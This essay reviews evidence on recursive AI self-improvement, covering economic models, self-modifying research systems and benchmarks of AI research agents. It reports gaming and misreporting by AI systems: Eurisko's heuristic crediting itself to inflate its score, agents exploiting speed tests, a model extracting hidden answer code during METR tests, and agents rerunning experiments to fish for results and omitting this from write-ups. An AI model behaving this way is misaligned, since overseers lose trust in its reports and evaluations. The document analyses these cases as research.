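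If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, the two are substitutes. Automated researchers can then make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones, and an explosion again requires only that r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and with fixed compute there is a limit to what extra labour can do. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

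The limit may still be high. With equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited labour would raise research effort 32-fold. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research and looked to other industries, where labour and equipment are often complements.

Past growth in compute and research labour provides an argument against strong complementarity between them. Compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, but research labour has grown by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, the scarcer one should have halted progress long ago. The argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because those models have also grown enormously. A company may have thousands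 of times more compute than it once did and still be unable to run more of these experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tested both possibilities with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, and looked at how the mix changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when they used the amount of compute as the input, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. It was −0.10 when they used the number of near-frontier experiments instead. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that one input cannot replace the other at all.

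The same history supports opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace labour, depending on whether the price is measured per unit of compute or per near-frontier experiment. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their money on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if labour couldn't replace them.

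The data are too weak to favour either answer. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, the error would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second result depends especially on this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed either. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which fits badly with the assumed ratio. The first result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They say all their checks agree with it, but calculating compute prices differently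 lowers the elasticity to 0.89, which makes labour and compute complements.

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle much of this. Companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare the teams' progress. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish how much compute their experiments have used over time. To choose between the two versions of the economic model, researchers need to know whether experiments must grow with the largest AI models or small experiments can still predict what will work at full size.

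More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments would remove it. If automated researchers could learn from a run a thousandth of full size what now takes a run a hundredth of full size, they could do ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. The elasticity may also change as research grows. In an online discussion, Whitfill raised the possibility that it falls below 1 partway through, in which case an explosion would start and then stop.

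### Time to train the next model

Even with plenty of chips and ideas, a company has to wait while a new model trains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names training time and fixed compute as the two main obstacles. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the delay by training an existing model further, or by using methods that reach a given level of ability in less time. There is no direct evidence of how much time either approach can save.

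The standard model leaves this delay out because it treats improvement as continuous. In the earlier example, with r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than five years, so the formula gives infinitely efficient software by then. Few people take that literally, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the prediction would fail even if there were no limit on how good software can get. He models research as a series of separate rounds, and calls the time each round takes the "generation time". A finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can't add up to infinity. Growth can therefore become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before that date.

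Suppose that in the r = 1.5 example each generation of models brings one doubling and no generation can take less than three months. The seventh doubling takes three months, so the acceleration stops there, at four times the original pace. Researchers could gather more improvements while each model trains, so that each generation brings more than one doubling. Progress would then keep accelerating, but it still wouldn't reach infinity.

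Ord expects a minimum generation time to produce several phases. Growth starts at the rate human researchers can manage, speeds up as AI shortens each generation, settles at a much faster steady rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as the software nears its limits. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

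### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

In an analysis that first appeared in July 2026, a team led by Tom Cunningham of METR tried to compare today's AI with the threshold. They broke the loop into three links and multiplied their strengths. The first link, r, is how much software improves with more research effort. The second is how much more research effort a more capable model provides, and the third is how much more capable models become when software improves. If the product is greater than 1, progress can accelerate without more chips or staff.

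The calculation uses r = 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures ability with Epoch AI's capability index, which rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They then estimate the actual gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported becoming about four times as productive with Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

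Their conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable but easy to overturn. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one of the estimates they list, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the estimated gain. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

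The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, those points were worth about 17% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. To check, companies would need to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They would also need to test how much more their staff achieve with a new model than with the previous one.

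A result above 1 is evidence for self-sustaining progress, but only over the range measured, because the strength of each link can change. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the growth curve. Near the threshold, tiny differences lead to very different futures, and current measurements are far too rough to detect those differences.

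Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities appear in the condition for a self-sustaining loop, so AI could keep getting better at making AI software more efficient while its usefulness elsewhere rose slowly, for instance because other fields lacked data. They consider an acceleration confined to easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might still spread if a system working to raise its benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from very little data, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

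## Systems built to improve AI systems

The economic models describe how strong a feedback loop in AI research would have to be, but they can't show whether anyone can build one. Researchers have been trying to build one on a small scale for more than forty years. In most of their systems, a program proposes a change to some piece of AI software, tests the changed version, keeps it if it scores higher, then repeats the process.

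A rising score shows that the software is improving. For progress to sustain itself, the program that proposes the changes must improve too, but the score can rise for a long time even if that program stays the same. Few teams have measured the two kinds of improvement separately.

### Eurisko

Lenat started on Eurisko in 1976, after his earlier program AM had rediscovered a good deal of elementary mathematics and then stopped finding useful concepts. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. For example, it could turn code that recognises a set of sets into code that recognises a list of lists by replacing "set" with "list" throughout. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributes AM's success to the close match between Lisp and mathematics, which meant that a small change to a short program often gave another useful concept. Small changes rarely worked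 once the definitions had grown from two lines to half a page. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, say AM's ultimate limitation was that it couldn't discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, for the fields it opened up.

Lenat designed Eurisko to remove that limitation by applying its heuristics to one another. At first, almost all the new rules were useless because each rule was still a large block of code. Lenat divided the rules into many small labelled parts, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce useful rules.

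Eurisko's best-known success came in a 1981 tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which players design a fleet of ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between designs and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships with many small weapons, while most rivals brought about 20 ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko won, and it won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. The second win came partly from reusing a heuristic from the first year, to choose nearly extreme designs.

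So some of what Eurisko learned still worked after the task changed, but much of the rest exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. A hit then left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also entered 146 concepts about the game by hand, and each morning he deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gives himself 60% of the credit for the win.

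Lenat tried the program in seven other fields, with mixed results. In chip design, it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced about 200 interesting concepts but no powerful new heuristic specific to the field. The general method carried over to new fields, but according to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, the program was held back because people had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for each one.

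Eurisko made some progress at improving how it made improvements. It once loosened a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions, found the new version useless, and deleted it. It then wrote a permanent rule against that kind of change. But every change it made to its own control code, which selects its next task, introduced a bug. Lenat gives no measurement of whether later heuristics came faster than earlier ones.

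### Neural architecture search

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to design others. Their "controller" network, described in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out each design, including the size of each layer and how the layers connect. They trained each design to classify small images and rewarded the controller according to the design's accuracy on images held back from training. After 12,800 designs, the best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, about a tenth of a percentage point better than the best comparable human design.

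The gains carried over to related tasks. A component that the method found for predicting words also worked well for predicting single characters. The next year, a Google team built a component it had found using small images into a network for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design.

The search method's contribution was less clear. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same range of possibilities and did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks. This was probably because people had already put most of the useful knowledge into the list of permitted parts and connections, so even a random design was usually decent.

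A self-improving system needs to be compared with a simpler one that has the same budget and starting materials. Architecture search is only weak evidence about self-improvement. The controller proposed better architectures as a run went on, but people chose how it learned, and it never redesigned itself.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system as keeping a population of programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. The best are added to the population. AlphaEvolve can change any code that a program can score, so it has a far wider range than architecture search.

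Google has put some of AlphaEvolve's results into everyday use on its own AI infrastructure, so these gains held outside the test in which the system found them. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues report that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. The system also sped up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on AI chips, by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

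A 1% cut in training time is small. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every four and a half months, the rate Chan and colleagues used, ordinary software progress saves as much in about two days. But the 1% cut came from a single routine, and a company has many routines to optimise.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so a faster way to train Gemini should eventually help AlphaEvolve too. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains from this loop as moderate and say each cycle takes months. They did not test whether AlphaEvolve made new discoveries faster after benefiting from its earlier ones.

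AlphaEvolve still depends on people to specify the task. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips, and a programmer provides expert instructions, starting code and the evaluator. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve made the search much faster, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts still spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out how to score solutions.

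Much simpler loops can also find improvements. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program changes a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model's error falls. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the program kept about 20 of the 700 changes it tried. Together, the kept changes cut the time to match GPT-2's performance by 11%, and they also helped on a model twice as deep. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model.

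### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, which improve other software, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. Its name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

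The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the code that determines what tools the model has, what input it gets and how it checks its work. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The archive keeps weaker agents because a feature that doesn't help at first may make a later one possible.

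After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The agents had added better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work. Zhang and colleagues found that these features also helped with other language models, on the other benchmark and in programming languages other than the one used for selection.

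These gains come from better use of a fixed model. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because of the expense. It also couldn't change how it chose agents from the archive.

### AIDE²

In July 2026, Weco, a company that builds research agents, announced AIDE², whose task is closer to AI research than fixing software is. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code and a fixed dollar budget, and tries to raise the code's score. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving harnesses. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps the new version only if that version's solutions do better on data the inner agent never sees.

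In the main run, which lasted eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites, so the seven in the main run may have been luck.

The accepted changes solved practical problems. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final version divided its effort among five strategies and regularly tried the best solution under a different strategy. The final version also read a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for new attempts.

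Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in selection. It matched or beat Weco's production agent on all of them. Some of the largest gains came from improving the core of a physics-based weather model, a subject absent from the selection tasks. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs, but the improved agents reached nearly the same solution in each run, while the production agent came close to it in at most one.

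This is transfer of skill in the sense used earlier, because nobody adapted the agents to weather forecasting. But the new task, like the old ones, was to change some code to raise a score. The result shows that skill at this kind of work can carry over to another subject, but it gives little reason to expect the agents to be better at deciding which score is worth raising.

### Whether improvers get better at improving

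Weco's production agent wrote the changes throughout the main run and was not itself changed, so the seven accepted rewrites do not show that AIDE² became better at rewriting agents. The gaps between successive improvements were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps. They didn't shrink, and there was no reason to expect them to when the same agent was writing the changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses its improved agents to make further changes. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, and the self-modifying system did better. This suggests that better coding agents made better modifications. The effect depends on editing an agent being a coding task itself. Improvement at an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry, would probably not make an agent better at editing its own code.

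Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that makes changes, and it can rewrite both. On coding, hyperagents performed about as well as the original machine. They were also tested on predicting which papers a conference would accept and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. On both tasks, the original machine had a median score of zero until people adapted it by hand. The hyperagents reached 0.710 on the paper task and 0.372 on the robot task, slightly above the hand-adapted version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

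The researchers then separately measured the system's skill at improving agents. They froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They define "improvement@50" as the test score of the best agent it produces minus the starting agent's score.

The median gain was 0.0 with the original improver and 0.630 with hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave 0.620, while transferring only the part that does tasks gave 0.100. The improvers had written themselves tools for tracking scores and a memory for storing conclusions from earlier attempts, both useful in any field.

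This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can become better at making improvements and carry that ability to a new field. The hyperagents carried over something closer to a method than a skill, since they scored zero on the mathematics task at first and needed 50 scored attempts to learn it. Part of the gain also came from fixing a basic fault. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and its improver, which was deliberately simple, usually failed to correct this.

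A longer experiment suggests that the advantage is mainly a head start. After 200 rounds of modifying themselves, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting fresh reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Gains were also much smaller when the system started from a good grading program, with accuracy on the full benchmark rising from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Srikanth and colleagues also ran a harder test of AIDE², which they call the ignition test. They put the improved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's production agent in the same role. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, but the researchers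 consider the result inconclusive because each agent made only three runs.

The two results are compatible because the hyperagents had to beat a crude improver, while AIDE² had to beat one that engineers had refined for two years. An AI company would be in a position like AIDE²'s, because its researchers already use good tools. Nobody has yet shown that, when the starting tools are already good, a self-improved system is better at making the next improvement than the system before it.

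One possible reason is that these loops select agents that score well on tasks but may be poor starting points for further changes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by judging each agent on how well its descendants perform. The same survey reports that the gains of SICA, another self-editing coding agent, ran out as the agent's framework became saturated. Better code around a fixed model may only improve an agent so much.

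### Why the score limits the loop

All these systems need a score to decide which changes to keep. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) observe in *who evaluates the evaluator* that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends both on how good the system is and on how well people measure improvement. If two coding agents pass every test in a suite, the results give no basis for choosing between them. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents a method that its developers say avoids this plateau.

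Chance can hide small improvements long before a benchmark is saturated. Suppose an agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about one point, and a developer wants the measured difference between two versions to be at least twice its standard error. A one-point improvement then takes about eight runs of each version to confirm, half a point takes 32, and a quarter of a point takes 128. As the easy gains run out, each remaining one takes more runs to confirm, and a loop that skips the extra runs will accept changes that were merely lucky. Testing an improver takes even more computation, because each measurement requires a whole series of rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues give this as the reason they could not settle the ignition test.

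The system also has to be unable to tamper with its own score. Eurisko rated its heuristics by how useful they had been, on a scale up to 1,000, and one of the first it wrote, H59, soon reached 999. It did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's heuristics could change any of its code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it.

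Recent systems also limit agents' influence over their own evaluation. Hyperagents cannot change how the main experiments evaluate them, and AIDE² selects agents using hidden data. Hiding the data seems to have helped beyond the tasks used for selection. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up kernels, then checked whether the gains carried over to real training code. The original agent exploited the speed test in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final version and 39% for Weco's production agent. They don't know which rewrites reduced the exploitation. The final agent also contained a patch for a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. The patch was harmless, but it shows that the agent could affect part of its own evaluation.

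Even a hidden score only approximates what people want. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in real use. Much of AI research lacks even a good approximate measure. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the concern that a system unable to tell whether its own results are good could stall after one round.

The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* shows how hard it is to supply such a score for research judgement. No program can check whether a paper deserves to be published, so *Hyperagents* scored its agents on how often they matched past conference decisions. A loop trained this way can learn to predict what reviewers will accept, but it has no way to detect their mistakes.

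## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Most tests of AI research ability use well-specified tasks, such as making a model train faster, and agents do well on them. A few newer tests give an agent a whole research question or ask it which of two ideas is better, and agents do much worse on these.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do on their own. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

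METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on expert estimates. It then runs an agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, then

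chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
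| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that b is about 0.59. This gives the model a 74% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task and a 40% chance at a 24-hour one. Because the curve is so shallow, a few extra successes on long tasks raise the estimated horizon a lot, which is one reason its 95% interval runs from 5 to 61 hours.

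The other reason is a shortage of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Its suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that any horizon above that length is unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR calling the result for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy".

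Cheating makes the newest values even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

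In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

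The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong writer, reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

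AI ability may not grow steadily even when the doubling time is steady. The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people about thirty minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about two, but that longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

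### Tasks from inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results of most of them. OpenAI built its own suite from real research work, including debugging research systems, improving training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. It combines the results into what it calls a Recursive Self-Improvement index. The technology site The Decoder reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% on the index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%.

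Despite its name, the index measures how well a model does research tasks, and a high score doesn't show that each model improves the next one faster. The test suite is internal, so outsiders can't run it. They also can't tell whether a model scoring 57.9% is close to replacing a person, because they don't know how much each kind of task counts or what a skilled researcher would score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

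Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their results were uneven, as they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. Such a system can be very useful as long as somebody checks its work.

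These results fall far short of METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, and reports that horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

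Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who have never seen the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the codebase might finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day, so an hour-long task at OpenAI can involve much more work than one in METR's suite. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the agent also lacks the employee's knowledge, which limits how much work it can take over. Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to results that its *Our latest work* lists for 17 November 2026.

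### Rediscovering a method

Real company tasks are still mostly parts of projects that someone else planned. InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye described in October 2026, tests whether an agent can carry a project from the first idea to a working method. Epoch AI chose a recent human-written paper that the models hadn't seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Without internet access, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent's score was its gain over the baseline divided by SDPO's gain.

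Sol reached 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

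Making a known method work takes skill, so a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released after Epoch AI had built the test, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper but still didn't match SDPO. Astra got closest by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. All these results concern a single method.

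### Shadow evaluations

Many research questions, unlike benchmarks, have no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. The findings weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on these questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

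Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, more money for experiments, and full web access. It could send drafts to AI reviewers and start helper agents. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper scored 2 and the second scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and only one technical fault needed a human fix. This surprised the research team. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

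The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. After several detectors failed, the other argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

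AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, the other grader, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". Neither agent started over, though each had more than half of its model budget left at the end.

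The agents had six days, much less time than the authors took, and the authors' training runs used far more computing power. No human researcher tackled the same question with the same budget, so the scores don't show how far agents are behind people under equal conditions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not to how few there were. That is a good reply for these two runs. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some members of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team discloses this and has released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public.

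A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. This time the agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If that limit also applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's result there understates what the underlying model can do.

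The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and, unlike in InnovationEval, didn't inflate their results. This may be because a paper has no single score that agents can raise by rerunning an experiment.

It is harder to test how well an agent chooses a research question than how well it answers one. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its own question and produces a finished paper without human research input. AI reviewers rated its five papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, but below main-conference standard and low in novelty. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions, so they are only a rough guide.

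In a similar task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but METR's own wording is probably the better guide, and it suggests that agents are improving at this kind of work too.

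### Telling good ideas from bad

Two studies from August 2026 distinguish between finding a method that works and predicting which idea will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

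This is an impressive result on a problem people care about, and it suggests that agents can do more than routine engineering. But someone had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could try a method, see whether deception went down, and try again. An agent would have no such feedback on a failure that nobody has noticed, or on one that appears only in much larger models.

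*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models without that signal. Models saw 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and picked the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

A score of 60% on only 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. About one guesser in 25 would do as well by luck, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. The gap between the model and people is clearer. Still, 77% is far from perfect, which means experts often disagree about which idea is better. Peer review has the same problem. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

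When Sarah Wang (2026) reran TASTE in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Newer models should have done better if research judgement improved along with general ability. TASTE covers only written proposals for safety research, and a model might judge better after seeing early results. But the rerun provides no evidence that research judgement comes automatically with the skills that have made agents much better at coding.

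### Can many cheap experiments replace judgement?

An AI company might not need good judgement if it can afford to test every idea. Suppose one idea in fifty works. An agent that picks at random needs 50 tests on average to find a good idea. A researcher who can rule out four-fifths of the bad ideas in advance, without losing any good ones, needs about 11. Saving those 39 or so tests is worth about $390 if each test costs $10, which is less than a day's pay for the researcher, but about $39 million if each test costs $1 million.

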